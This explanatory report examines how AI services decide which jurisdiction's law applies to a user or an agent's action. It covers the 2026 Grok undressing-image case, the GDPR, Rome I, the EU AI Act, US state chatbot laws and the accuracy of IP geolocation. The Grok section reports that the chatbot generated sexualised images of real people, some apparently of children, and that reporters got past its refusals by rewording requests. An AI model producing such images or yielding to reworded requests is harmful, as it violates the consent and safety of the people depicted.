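# Working out which jurisdiction's law applies to an AI user or an AI agent's action

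## What has to be located, and why it matters

Some AI services apply a rule only to people or actions connected to a particular place, so the same request produces a picture in one country and a refusal in another. To apply such a jurisdiction-conditional rule, a company has to work out which place's law governs a user or action, then find evidence of the facts that are decisive under that law. AI agents, which take actions such as browsing, buying or running code as well as answering, make this harder because they can act in a country where neither the user nor the server is located.

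On 14 January 2026, the social media platform X announced a rule of this kind for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can use inside X. The platform would now geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement in Kapoor (2026), *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Geoblocking means refusing a service or feature to connections that appear to come from a given place.

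### The Grok case

Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures on the platform, and many asked it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which some 23,000 appeared to depict children. These figures later entered the record in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Around 9 January, the company limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced his own a few hours before X published its statement.

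That statement contained one restriction for the whole world and another for certain places. Everywhere, the Grok account on X would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. X would stop users from generating images of real people in such clothing only where the law forbade it. Readers had trouble telling the two restrictions apart, and The Record's *Elon Musk's X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* said it was unclear which ability X had removed and which it had only geoblocked. X did not list the jurisdictions where the second restriction applied, though TechSpot (2026) identified the United Kingdom as one of them. Matthews (2026) pointed out that X had not mentioned the separate Grok website.

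Reporters tested the block at once. In Britain, Grok refused some requests, but The Verge found that free accounts could still undress women in photographs, often after users reworded the request, according to TechSpot. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported for the Associated Press that a free account in California still produced images of people in bikinis on 15 January. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain ran the largest test, uploading clothed photographs of themselves and each other. Grok returned sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

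These results are weaker evidence about the geoblock than they appear. A rule like X's works only if the service places the user in the right country and recognises the request as one of the forbidden kind. X may have allowed a bikini picture requested from California because it regarded such pictures as legal there. If the request came from London, at least one of the two steps failed, and the content filter is the more likely one because rewording the request often worked. The Reuters totals combine American and British attempts, so they cannot show whether the geoblock failed.

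Even with a perfect filter, X would have had to determine the user's location before every refusal, and it did not specify in its statement what location meant. It left unclear, for example, whether a Londoner on holiday in Dubai or a Texan changing planes at Heathrow for two hours would count as a user in Britain.

The relevant location may also be that of the person depicted, rather than the user. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation 'remains ongoing' as X claims to have restricted Grok use* pointed out within days that a paying user in a country that allows such images could still make one of somebody living in a country that forbids them. In March, at the request of Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, the Amsterdam District Court prohibited xAI from undressing people living in the Netherlands unless they expressly consent. Blocking Dutch connections would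 not satisfy the order, because a user in Texas could still upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht.

Offlimits (2026) concluded that the ban works worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. Offlimits won the case, but this is its own reading, and the judge confined that part of the order to residents of the Netherlands. In practice Offlimits is probably right, because a photograph seldom shows where its subject lives. The companies told the court that they had applied their safeguards for real people globally since 20 January. If so, the geographical limit lasted less than a week. But the second Reuters batch came after that date, and on 9 March Offlimits was still able to make a video of a man undressing.

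### Five places for one user

When the question is where the user is, an AI company can be looking for any of five things:

- the person, meaning the human being at the keyboard;
- the device on which that person runs the app or the browser;
- the exit point, where the traffic joins the public internet, and which a virtual private network (VPN) can put in another country;
- the account, or the company that holds it, with its billing address and place of registration;
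- the computer that runs the model, usually in a data centre.

For most people at home the first three coincide, so the distinction is easy to overlook, but all five can differ without anyone hiding anything. Suppose an accountant spending a week in Portugal uses her tablet to operate her office desktop in Norway, where she has a chatbot open. The company network sends the desktop's traffic to the internet through a gateway in Germany. Her employer, a firm in Ireland, holds and pays for the account, and the model runs in a data centre in Virginia, in the United States. A provider that checks only the connection will treat her as a user in Germany, although she, her device and her employer are all elsewhere.

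Which of the five locations matters depends on the connecting factor, the fact that a given law uses to tie a case to a place, such as residence or the place where damage occurs. Under the Amsterdam order, the decisive person is whoever appears in the photograph, not the user.

### Applicable law, courts and company policy

Applicable law is the body of law that governs a given person, contract, harm or act. It determines, for example, whether making a certain picture is a legal wrong. A court's jurisdiction, meaning its power to hear the dispute, is a separate question, and a court with jurisdiction may have to apply another country's law.

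The Amsterdam District Court took the two questions in turn, first asking whether it could hear a case against two American companies and an Irish one. For the undressing images, the judge relied on an article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, that lets people sue where they habitually live. For the child-abuse images, the judge had jurisdiction over the Irish company because the alleged damage occurred in the Netherlands. The judge could also hear the remaining claims against the American companies under a Dutch procedural rule that lets a court hear closely connected claims together.

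The judge then turned to the applicable law. The GDPR governed the first group of claims. The second group were tort claims, meaning claims for civil wrongs. The judge applied Dutch law to these because both sides had argued on the assumption that it applied, which amounted to a choice of law under EU rules. So geography was a large part of why the case came before an Amsterdam judge, but the parties' own conduct determined which tort law applied.

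American lawsuits over Grok have involved a long fight just over which court should hear them. Four people who say that Grok made sexualised images of them sued in San José, and xAI wants the case moved to Texas because X's terms of service have directed users to courts in northern Texas since November 2024. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026) describes the dispute over whether three of the plaintiffs accepted those terms by clicking a "Got it" button; the fourth is not alleged to use X. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing over images of herself, objects in Fortune (2026) that the terms cover her own use of the platform, while her complaint is about what other people did with her picture. Resolving these arguments will settle which court hears the cases, but not where the harm occurred or which state's law defines it.

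A provider's own regional policy is a third matter. X chose where to geoblock Grok, and a company can forbid more or less than the law does. Whether a system refuses or answers a request in one country is therefore poor evidence of whether the request is legal there. Some policies apply the same rule everywhere and so need no evidence of location. When the Reuters reporters put the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three declined, and the Irish Examiner quotes refusals that cite consent and ethics without mentioning any country's statute. A uniform rule of this sort holds people everywhere to the strictest version. Ofcom did not demand that, and The Record quotes the regulator as saying that platforms have ways to protect people in the UK without cutting off users elsewhere.

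### Why several laws can apply at once

In a private lawsuit, a court usually applies one country's law to each claim. But several countries' criminal and regulatory laws can apply to the same event, because each legislature decides for itself which facts bring a case within its statute. If a man in London asks Grok, inside X, to edit a picture of a woman who lives in Utrecht so that she appears undressed, he may have committed an offence in Britain. The platform owes duties under Britain's Online Safety Act because he is in the UK, and on the Amsterdam judge's reasoning, the use of her picture breaches her rights under the GDPR.

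The Hindustan Times' *Global regulators crack down on explicit content on Elon Musk's Grok* lists authorities that acted on the same service under their own rules in the first weeks of 2026. India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene images, Indonesia invoked its anti-pornography laws, and Italy's data-protection authority warned of serious privacy violations. Australia's regulator assessed images of adults under a scheme for image-based abuse, but found that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet Australia's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material.

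The company's location did not decide which law applied. X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in Britain, is based in Dublin, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns its duties towards people in the UK. The case was still open in mid-October, and fines could reach £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU has since added a ban to its AI Act. From 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images cannot be sold, put into service or used in the Union. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

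Being in the right country is sometimes not enough for a law to apply. Ofcom said during its investigation that it could not examine the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because of how the Online Safety Act relates to chatbots. If two people in the same London flat sent Grok the same request, one through X and the other through Grok's own website, Ofcom could investigate only the one sent through X. A provider would therefore need to know which product each person was using, as well as where they were.

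### Who has to decide

Either the developer that builds the model or the deployer that offers it to users may have to make the decision. In the Grok case these are separate companies under common ownership, and the Amsterdam District Court gave them separate orders. xAI, the developer, argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge held that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. The Dublin company, which offers X in the Netherlands, may not offer Grok there while xAI breaches either of the court's two bans. For X Corp., the Texan company that runs the platform outside Europe, only a breach of the ban on undressing residents of the Netherlands triggers the restriction. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 a day for noncompliance, up to €10 million.

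This division of labour makes it easy for a company to treat the check as somebody else's job. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports under the Act, which governs online platforms. She argues that it should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system.

A reseller (a cloud platform, app or other intermediary that passes on access to someone else's model) may be the only party that knows the customer's address, while the developer sees traffic from the reseller's servers. A company can also leave the decision to the model by instructing it to apply a regional rule during a conversation. The model then has only the information the company provides and anything the user mentions.

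Whoever decides which law applies has to start by identifying the fact that the law's test depends on, because evidence of a different fact won't help. They then have to gather evidence from the connection, the device, the account and the conversation, and trace the user through any reseller in between. An agent's task has to be split into separate acts, since a purchase in one country and a message to another may fall under different laws. Some doubt will usually remain, so the last step is to choose between blocking some people the law does not cover and letting through some it does.

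## What each law asks about: presence, residence, targeting or effect

The wording of a law, often a single definition, determines whether a provider has to find out where a person is, where they live, or only how the provider has marketed its own product. Four connecting factors cover most of the laws that matter to AI services: physical presence, ordinary residence (the country where a person normally lives), targeting (directing a service at the people of a place) and effect (the place where a system's work ends up). Some laws combine two of them. Some AI companies also restrict access according to who owns the customer, but this is usually company policy, not a legal requirement.

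### Physical presence

Utah has the plainest test, which is presence. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a chapter on chatbots that offer something close to therapy, protects every "Utah user" and defines the term as anyone located in the state at the time of use. Nationality and home address make no difference, so the chapter covers a tourist in Salt Lake City but not a Provo resident who is spending the weekend in Las Vegas.

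The supplier has to tell a Utah user that the chatbot is an AI before she can use it, again at the start of a conversation if she has been away for more than seven days, and whenever she asks. With narrow exceptions, the supplier may not sell or share her health information or anything she types, or use what she types to choose which outside products to advertise to her. Each violation can cost $2,500. Because these duties arise in particular conversations, a supplier that wants to apply them only in Utah needs evidence of where the user is during the conversation, such as a location reading from her phone. A billing address isn't enough, because she may be somewhere else when she uses the chatbot.

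The chapter also applies only to generative AI that holds conversations like those a person would have with a licensed therapist, and only if the supplier presents it as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe it can. A general assistant may fall outside the chapter even if a user confides in it.

Utah again chose presence as the test for pornography sites in its *Online Age Verification Amendments* (2026), under which a person who is actually in the state counts as present even if a VPN makes them appear to be elsewhere.

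Illinois also has an AI therapy law, but it may not work the same way. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy "to the public in this State", including through internet-based AI, unless a professional with an Illinois licence conducts it. The legislature defined a licensed professional and peer support, but didn't specify whether a member of the public has to be in Illinois or live there.

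In *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, the lawyers Ceriotti and Fowler describe the act as regulating therapy for "Illinois residents", a phrase that does not appear in the statute. A residence test would protect a Chicagoan on holiday in Florida but not a Floridian visiting Chicago, while a presence test would do the reverse.

Presence seems the more natural reading, since "in this State" describes where the public is. But the ban also covers advertising and offering, so a company could break it by running advertisements in Chicago for an AI therapist, even if nobody there ever used it. The evidence of that offence would be the company's marketing records, and no user's location would matter. Because penalties can reach $10,000 per violation, a cautious provider would treat both residents and visitors as covered until a court or the state's licensing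 department settles the question.

### Ordinary residence

Australia's age limit for social media depends on residence, but the residence test is in a different statute from the age limit. The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep "age-restricted users" from having accounts, and defines such a user as an Australian child under 16. The *Online Safety Act 2021* defines an Australian child as a child who is ordinarily resident in Australia.

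Australia's minimum age for social media accounts depends on where a child lives, which is easy to miss if one stops after the first statute. A platform does not have to shut out a 14-year-old from Auckland during her two weeks in Sydney, but it cannot let a 14-year-old from Sydney open an account while his family is in Bali. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024) summarised the rule as applying to "individuals in Australia under the age of 16", which would give the wrong result in both cases.

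Residence is harder to prove than presence because no fixed length of stay establishes it. eSafety's *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs* acknowledges that Australian law neither defines "ordinarily resident" nor sets a period that platforms must use. It warns international students under 16 that they may lose their accounts if the signals suggest they are in Australia for a significant period or indefinitely. Duration and intention therefore both count, and a platform would need to collect evidence over weeks, such as the user's country settings and mobile network. One evening on a foreign connection should hardly affect the result, but a family's move abroad should change it, and eSafety expects platforms to hear appeals from users whose ordinary residence has changed.

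The Australian law's second geographical condition concerns the service. A platform meets it if any of its material is accessible to users in Australia, even if the platform has no Australian advertising, staff or prices. The law therefore covers almost any large social platform in the world, but only for children who live in Australia. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time is not covered, because the definition requires social interaction between two or more users. X, which contains Grok, is on the regulator's list of covered platforms. A company that fails to take reasonable steps faces fines of up to A$49.5 million.

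### Presence and an offer: the GDPR

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company with no base in the EU when it processes data about people who are in the EU and the processing relates to offering them goods or services there, paid or free, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A user's presence in the EU is not enough on its own.

Companies with an establishment in the Union come under Article 3(1) instead. It covers any processing they do in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the user is. When an Irish subsidiary runs the service, as X's does in Europe, whether the user is travelling mostly doesn't affect whether the law applies.

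The EDPB, the board of European data-protection authorities, says in its guidelines on the GDPR's territorial scope that Article 3(2) applies only if the person is in the Union when the company makes the offer or does the monitoring, however brief either is. The person's citizenship and residence are irrelevant. The company must also be intentionally targeting people in the Union, so serving one by accident does not count.

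The guidelines apply this to travellers. The GDPR doesn't cover an Australian news app when a subscriber reads it on holiday in Germany, because the app is offered only to users in Australia and requires an Australian phone number. It also doesn't cover a news app that an American tourist downloads in Europe if the app is priced only in dollars and aimed at the American market. But it does cover a US start-up whose city map for tourists includes Paris and Rome, because the start-up offers a service to people in those cities and monitors them by using their location to choose advertisements. An American in Rome could therefore have GDPR rights against one app on his phone but not another.

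Being European doesn't help someone who is elsewhere. A bank that operates only in Taiwan owes its German customers there nothing under the GDPR.

The harder case is a European who signs up at home and then travels. According to the EDPB, processing EU residents' data outside the Union doesn't trigger the GDPR unless it relates to a specific offer directed at people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. If someone subscribes in Munich to a service that the company sells to Germans, and then uses it in Utah, the GDPR seems to still apply. None of the EDPB's examples settles this case, but the Australian news app is close. A subscriber's trip to Germany doesn't bring that app under the GDPR, because the company is still serving its Australian market. By the same reasoning, a company serving the German market probably remains subject to the GDPR when a German subscriber travels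 to Utah.

Sometimes a provider also needs to know which EU country is involved. Each country can set the age, from 13 to 16, at which children may consent to online services using their data.

### What counts as targeting

The EDPB draws its idea of targeting partly from the EU Court's 2010 judgment in two joined disputes about holidays. In one, Peter Pammer sued in Austria to recover money for a freighter voyage he had booked through a German intermediary. In the other, an Austrian hotel, the Alpenhof, sued Oliver Heller, who lived in Germany and had refused to pay for his stay. Heller had booked using an email address he found on the internet, according to the University of Aberdeen's summary.

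Both cases were about which court could hear the claim. Under the EU regulation then in force, consumers could rely on their home courts if the trader "directed" its activities to their country. The Court had to decide whether a website that people there could open was enough.

The Court decided that the trader must have shown an intention to do business with consumers in that country. It began its reasoning with older kinds of advertising. When a trader buys space in a foreign newspaper, the expense is evidence that the trader wants customers abroad. A website reaches every country at no extra cost, whether or not its owner wants foreign customers, so its accessibility does not show intention. *Web Sites and Jurisdiction*, a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law, notes that the regulation had left unclear whether intention mattered. If intention had not been required, a guesthouse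 with a single web page would have been open to consumer claims in every Member State.

In the CJEU's *Pammer & Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the judges listed evidence from which a national court may infer that intention:

- the international nature of the activity, as with tourism;
- directions for reaching the trader from other Member States;
- a language or currency other than the usual one in the trader's country, if customers can also book and confirm in that language;
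- telephone numbers with an international code;
- payments to a search engine to bring the site to consumers in other Member States;
- a top-level domain other than that of the trader's own country, such as .de for an Austrian hotel;
- mention of customers from various Member States.

The list is not exhaustive, and a trader's explicit statement that it serves a named country is stronger evidence than most of the items on it. An email address does not show targeting, nor does the use of the trader's own language or currency.

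Some of these indicators suit chatbots badly. In 2010, a hotel website in a second language suggested that the hotel had paid for a translation to attract customers who spoke it. A language model can answer in German whether or not its developer wants German customers, so this ability is about as weak a sign of targeting as a website being accessible in Germany. A German sign-up page, prices in euros or a published list of supported countries that includes Germany would be much better evidence. The .ai domain is also unhelpful, because it is Anguilla's country domain and few of the companies using it are targeting customers there.

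All of this evidence concerns the provider's own decisions, so a company can find out whether it targets Germany by looking at its price list and advertising accounts, without locating any users.

### Consumer contracts and choice-of-law clauses

The same idea decides which law governs a consumer's contract with a chatbot company. *CJEU (Pammer and Alpenhof)* (2012), a note in the *European Review of Contract Law*, connects the Court's test to the comparable provision in the Rome I Regulation, which contains the EU's rules on the law applicable to contracts. EU legislators had written in the regulation's preamble that "directed activity" should have the same meaning in both provisions. They also repeated an earlier declaration that a website's language and currency are irrelevant. In *Pammer*, the Court read that declaration narrowly and allowed language and currency to count when they differ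 from those of the trader's own country.

Article 6 of Rome I applies when a person contracts with a business for purposes outside her trade or profession. The law of the country where she habitually lives governs the contract if the business operates in that country or directs its activities there, and the contract falls within those activities. Her location when she signs up, or when something goes wrong, is not part of the test.

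There is an exception for services that the business supplies entirely outside the consumer's home country, and it can lead a court in one country to apply another country's law. In a dispute like Alpenhof, a German guest of an Austrian hotel that markets itself in Germany can insist on a German court, but Austrian law would still govern his bill because the hotel provides the whole stay in Austria. The exception doesn't cover a chatbot subscription that works at home as well as on holiday.

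Most chatbot terms name a governing law, often that of an American state. Article 6(2) permits this, and the chosen law still applies to many questions, but the clause cannot take away protection that the consumer's home law makes mandatory. If a company that sells to Germans puts California law in its terms, a subscriber in Munich can still use the fourteen-day right to withdraw from a contract made at a distance, because German law doesn't allow the parties to exclude it. She can also rely on California law on other points where it is more generous to her.

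The clause has more force when the customer is a business, such as an employer that buys accounts for its staff, because Article 6 covers only consumers. It also has more force when the customer is a consumer whose country the company never targeted. In both cases the parties' choice of law generally stands, and if they made none, a default rule in Article 4 determines the governing law.

A clause of this kind cannot stop Utah's chatbot rules, the GDPR or the EU's AI Act from applying. These laws apply when certain facts exist, and a regulator is not a party to the contract.

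### Output used in the Union

Under Article 2(1)(c), the AI Act applies to providers and deployers based outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the EU, wherever the user is located. Legislators were thinking of outsourcing. For example, a company in Rotterdam might send job applications to a contractor in Manila, who ranks them with an AI system and returns the ranking. The system, the contractor and the person using it are all in the Philippines, but the ranking affects applicants in the Netherlands. Without this provision, the employer could avoid the Act by sending the work abroad.

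The Act doesn't define what it means to use an output. Its preamble refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the Union, but the article doesn't mention intention. Suppose a consultant in Toronto generates a market report for a Canadian client, who forwards it to a colleague in Lyon. Under the article's wording, somebody has used the output in the Union. But the consultant didn't intend this, so is probably outside the Act under the preamble's wording. The Act might still apply to the consultant, because a preamble guides interpretation but cannot override an article.

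The best evidence of where an output will be used is the contract or the delivery address or, failing those, what the user says the work is for. The location of the user's internet connection is weak evidence, because the output may be used days later in a place the AI company never sees.

This provision is less important for consumer chatbots because Article 2(1)(a) already covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service there, wherever the provider is based. A company that sells its chatbot in Germany is therefore under the Act, and there is no need to trace individual answers. A person who uses AI for purely private purposes is not a deployer and has no deployer's duties.

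### A German traveller in Utah

The tests can lead to different laws when one person triggers several of them. Suppose a woman who lives in Munich is on holiday in Moab, Utah. She uses her work laptop, which routes its traffic through her employer's VPN to an exit point in the Netherlands, to talk to a chatbot that an American company markets as help with anxiety. She is an adult and uses her own account, which she opened at home through a German sign-up page and pays for in euros. The company has no establishment in the EU, and its terms choose California law.

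| Law | Decisive fact | Does it apply? | Could the provider know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's mental-health chatbot law | She is in Utah during the conversation | Yes | Not from the connection, which looks Dutch. It would need her device's location, or for her to mention Moab |
| Illinois's AI therapy act | Whether the company offers therapy to the public in Illinois | Not to her conversation, as she neither lives in Illinois nor is there | It knows where it advertises, and nothing connects her with Illinois |
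| Australia's social media age limit | Whether a child under 16 who ordinarily lives in Australia has an account on a social platform | No, on every part of the test | Yes, from the kind of service it runs |
| GDPR, Article 3(2) | Whether the processing relates to an offer made to people in the Union | Probably, because she accepted an offer aimed at Germany while she was there | Mostly, from its own marketing and her sign-up record |
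| AI Act, Article 2(1)(c) | Where somebody uses the output | Not while the advice stays in Utah. The company is under the Act anyway through Article 2(1)(a), because it sells the chatbot in Germany | Not where she uses the advice, but it knows where it sells |
| Rome I, Article 6 | She habitually lives in Germany, and the company directs its business there | Yes, in an EU court, so she keeps her mandatory German protection | Mostly, from her billing address and its own marketing |

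Utah's law is the only one in the table that requires the provider to know where she is that evening, and it is also the law for which the connection is most misleading. For the European laws, the company already has most of the evidence in its files.

The connection contributes little to the answer, as a small change to the story shows. Suppose she had never heard of the chatbot before her trip, and the company sells only to Americans, in dollars. She downloads it in Moab on the same laptop, through the same VPN. Utah's law still applies. The GDPR no longer does, because she was outside the Union when the company made its offer and the offer wasn't directed there. Rome I no longer preserves her protection under German law, and the company is outside Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act. Every European answer has changed, even though an address lookup would give the same result.

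If her employer held the account instead, Article 6 would drop out for yet another reason, since the contract would be between two businesses.

### Which conflicts are real

Dutch law does not apply to this conversation, because none of the tests depends on the exit point. A provider that classifies her as Dutch might still apply the GDPR correctly by luck, but it would miss Utah law.

The laws that apply overlap, but no law in the table requires what another forbids. Telling her at the start that the chatbot is an AI helps the company meet both Utah's rule and a similar one in the AI Act. Keeping her messages from advertisers satisfies Utah's law and gives European regulators no cause for complaint.

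It is more common for one place to forbid what another allows. Suppose a Chicago resident uses the same chatbot in the same hotel in Moab. Utah permits the service as long as the company makes its disclosures and protects her data. If the Illinois act protects only people who are in Illinois, it doesn't apply to her and there is no conflict. If it protects residents wherever they go, as Ceriotti and Fowler's summary implies, the company has to turn her away. Refusing her would comply with the act on either reading, but it might deny her something that is legal where she is. Better location data can't help the company decide, because its doubt is about what the statute means.

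The contract is different, because either German or Californian law, but not both, can govern whether the woman from Munich may withdraw from her subscription. A judge in Munich would apply Rome I and let her keep her German right to withdraw. A judge in California is not bound by Rome I and would use California's own rules on conflicting laws, which may give more weight to the clause in the company's terms. The two judges could therefore reach different results even if they agreed on where she was and where she lives.

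## Locating a connection by its IP address

Every request to a chatbot arrives with an IP address, the number the network uses to send the reply back. A provider can look up this number in a database to get a country, usually a state or region, and often a city, without asking the user. The lookup is cheap, so many services start with it when they have to apply a rule by location.

A provider sees the IP address of the connection's exit point, which may be in a different state from the user. Some databases try to give the user's location instead, but they can't do so for every connection. A database that correctly locates the exit point can therefore still give the wrong state under a law like Utah's, which depends on where the person is.

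Networks receive IP addresses in blocks and can use them wherever they like, so someone has to compile a map of where the addresses are used. Telephone numbers, by contrast, contain a country code, such as 61 for Australia, followed by digits that narrow down the area.

### How an address becomes a place

Mapping IP addresses to locations starts with registry records. Five regional registries allocate blocks of addresses to internet providers and other organisations, and publish each holder's name, postal address and country code. The country code is for the holder's head office, which may not be where anyone uses the addresses, according to *Where are you?*, APNIC Labs' account of a December 2025 workshop on IP geolocation. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that looks after the internet's long-term design, held the workshop.

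An internet provider's head office is usually in the same country as the connection, because most providers serve only one country, as the database vendor MaxMind explains in *IP geolocation accuracy*. The head office is much less helpful for finding a US state, since one American provider may serve dozens of them.

Network operators can add detail by publishing a geofeed, a text file that lists where they use their addresses. *A Format for Self-Published IP Geolocation Feeds* (Kline, Duleba and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8805, defines the format. Each line contains a block of addresses, a country, a region and a city. For example, the line `192.0.2.0/24,US,US-UT,Provo,` would place 256 addresses in Provo, Utah. The empty field at the end was for a postal code, which the standard now discourages because it can identify a household. An operator puts a link to the file in its registry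 record so that database vendors can find it.

Geofeeds are network operators' own claims about where their addresses are used, and many of the files are unreachable or badly formatted. For *Geoflaw*, Gasser and Beverly (2026) downloaded every geofeed they could find each week for three months. By November they had more than 5,000 files covering 1.6 million address blocks. Between 12% and 20% of the links failed each week, and about one file in five broke the format's rules. Operators can sign a geofeed cryptographically to prove that it comes from the holder of the addresses, but Gasser and Beverly found no signed files.

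Contradictions were rare. About 3,800 blocks had conflicting locations in different files, and in roughly a third of those cases the countries differed. One file listed a block of 256 addresses in Sydney and most likely listed the same addresses in Hong Kong, on a faulty line that left out the block's size. Another file listed them in Singapore. But most blocks appear in only one file, so there is usually no other entry to contradict a false one.

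A database vendor can test these claims by measuring delay. A computer at a known place, called a probe, sends a short message to the address and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 204 km in a millisecond, and the delay covers a round trip, so the machine that answers can be at most about 102 km away for each millisecond of delay. If a probe in Frankfurt gets its reply after 10 milliseconds, the machine is within 1,020 km and could be in Paris, Vienna or Rome. If the reply takes 0.3 milliseconds, the machine is within about 31 km. Each probe's limit draws a circle on the map, and the machine must be where the circles from several probes overlap.

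Congestion and detours lengthen the delay, which can make a circle too large but never too small. Marques and Gasser (2026) point out in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* that such a measurement can disprove a claimed location, provided the probe's own location is right. It can't confirm the claim, because many other places lie inside the same circle. The method is also better at telling distant countries apart than neighbouring states. A reply after 2 milliseconds leaves a circle more than 400 km across, which could contain parts of both Utah and Nevada.

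Vendors also use information about how networks route traffic and the names that operators give their equipment, which often contain airport codes. They accept corrections from people whose location they have recorded wrongly. Internet providers have no standard way to send a correction to every vendor, according to *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026).

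The vendor then weighs this evidence and enters one best guess for each range of addresses. The company that applies a location rule may never see the evidence or the database. *Geo-Network Operations* (Abley, 2025) describes how this works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Customers write rules of the form "if client is located in this place", and Cloudflare looks up each client's location using geolocation data it buys.

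### What the answer leaves out

A geofeed has no field for time, confidence or the type of network, as engineers from Akamai, a content-delivery company, complained at the workshop. Commercial databases supply some of this information, but a company that reads only the country code ignores it.

The missing date matters because organisations sell blocks of addresses across borders. When a block moves from a provider in Asia to one in Europe, some databases continue to list it in Asia for weeks or months, according to Iyengar and colleagues. Customers may also add to the delay by using an old copy of the database. Among the four databases Marques and Gasser studied, IPinfo releases updates daily, MaxMind on weekdays, IP2Location twice a month and DB-IP monthly.

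Without a measure of confidence, a guess looks the same as a well-supported location. If a vendor knows only that an address is American, it may enter a point in the middle of the country, which is how a Kansas farm became the recorded location of millions of addresses. MaxMind tries to prevent such misunderstandings by giving an accuracy radius, which defines a circle that probably contains the address. Some of its products also give a percentage confidence for the country and the state. However, *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% of the locations checked lay outside the radius in MaxMind's free database. In the worst tenth of cases, the error was at least ten times the radius.

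The type of network determines how much an address reveals about a user's location. A home broadband line and a VPN server in Provo could have identical entries in a geofeed, but the first would be good evidence that the user is in Utah and the second would be almost no evidence. Many vendors sell an additional label for VPN and proxy addresses, which a provider applying a legal rule should want at least as much as the city.

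It's also unclear what sort of location the entry describes. Iyengar and colleagues list four possibilities: where the user is, where the traffic leaves its network, where the network equipment is, and which jurisdiction's rules the network falls under. RFC 8805 doesn't specify which of these an operator should publish.

In its account of the workshop, APNIC Labs distinguishes two uses of the data. One is to find a "regulatory" location, the place whose rules apply to the person, and the other is to find a "network" location, the point from which a company can serve the connection fastest. Akamai wants the network location, so its data places a VPN user at the VPN's exit point, which is the right location for choosing a nearby server. MaxMind prioritizes finding the person using the device. The two vendors could therefore give different countries for the same address and both be right by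 their own standards.

Problems can arise when a company buys location data to make its service faster and later uses the same data to comply with a law. At a chatbot provider, for example, thorough tests could show that the data sends every user to the best server without showing how often it leads the provider to apply the wrong law. Even accurate data on where users are wouldn't settle cases under laws that depend on a user's residence or on whether a service targets people in the jurisdiction.

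### How often the answer is right

Vendors publish high accuracy figures for countries and much lower ones for states and cities. MaxMind estimates in *Geolocation accuracy* that it places 99.8% of users in the right country. For addresses in the United States, it estimates about 80% accuracy for the state and 66% for the city, counting anything within 50 km of the city as correct. These are a vendor's estimates of its own products, and the page is undated. MaxMind's other guide gives more cautious estimates of over 99% for countries "especially when excluding VPN usage", 55% to 80% for states or provinces, and 20% to 75% for cities.

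*A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010) lists MaxMind as already claiming 99.8% accuracy for countries. *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) reports that Shavitt and Zilberman tested several databases in 2011 and found that none came close to its claimed accuracy for countries. A second test from 2011, by Poese and colleagues, found better results for countries, but cities were often wrong by hundreds of kilometres.

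An independent test of a geolocation database requires many IP addresses whose real locations are known, and these are hard to find. In *A deep dive into the accuracy of IP Geolocation Databases*, Callejo, Gramaglia and colleagues (2021) used more than two billion samples to check two commercial databases, with the effect on online advertising in mind. Nabi and colleagues at Virginia Tech used a much smaller but geographically wider sample of 37,302 observations from 175 countries. They took locations from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices whose hosts report where they are, and from speed tests at schools with recorded coordinates, then compared them with the entries in four databases.

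Marques and Gasser used delay measurements from RIPE Atlas to find database entries that were physically impossible. Both work for IPinfo, which came first in their ranking. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested databases on "looking glasses", public servers that network operators provide for checking connections and whose locations they publish.

| Source | What it checked | Country | Smaller areas |
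|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMind | Its own products | 99.8% right | US state about 80% right, US city 66% |
| Nabi and colleagues | 37,302 observations from known places, four databases | Under 1% wrong in each database | Median error 3–16 km on fixed lines, 179–207 km on mobile networks |
| Marques and Gasser | About 1.4 million addresses on one day, four databases | Possible for 93.6–98.7% of IPv4 addresses and 80.7–89.0% of IPv6 addresses | Exact point possible for 89.4–97.7% of IPv4 and 70.5–84.8% of IPv6 |
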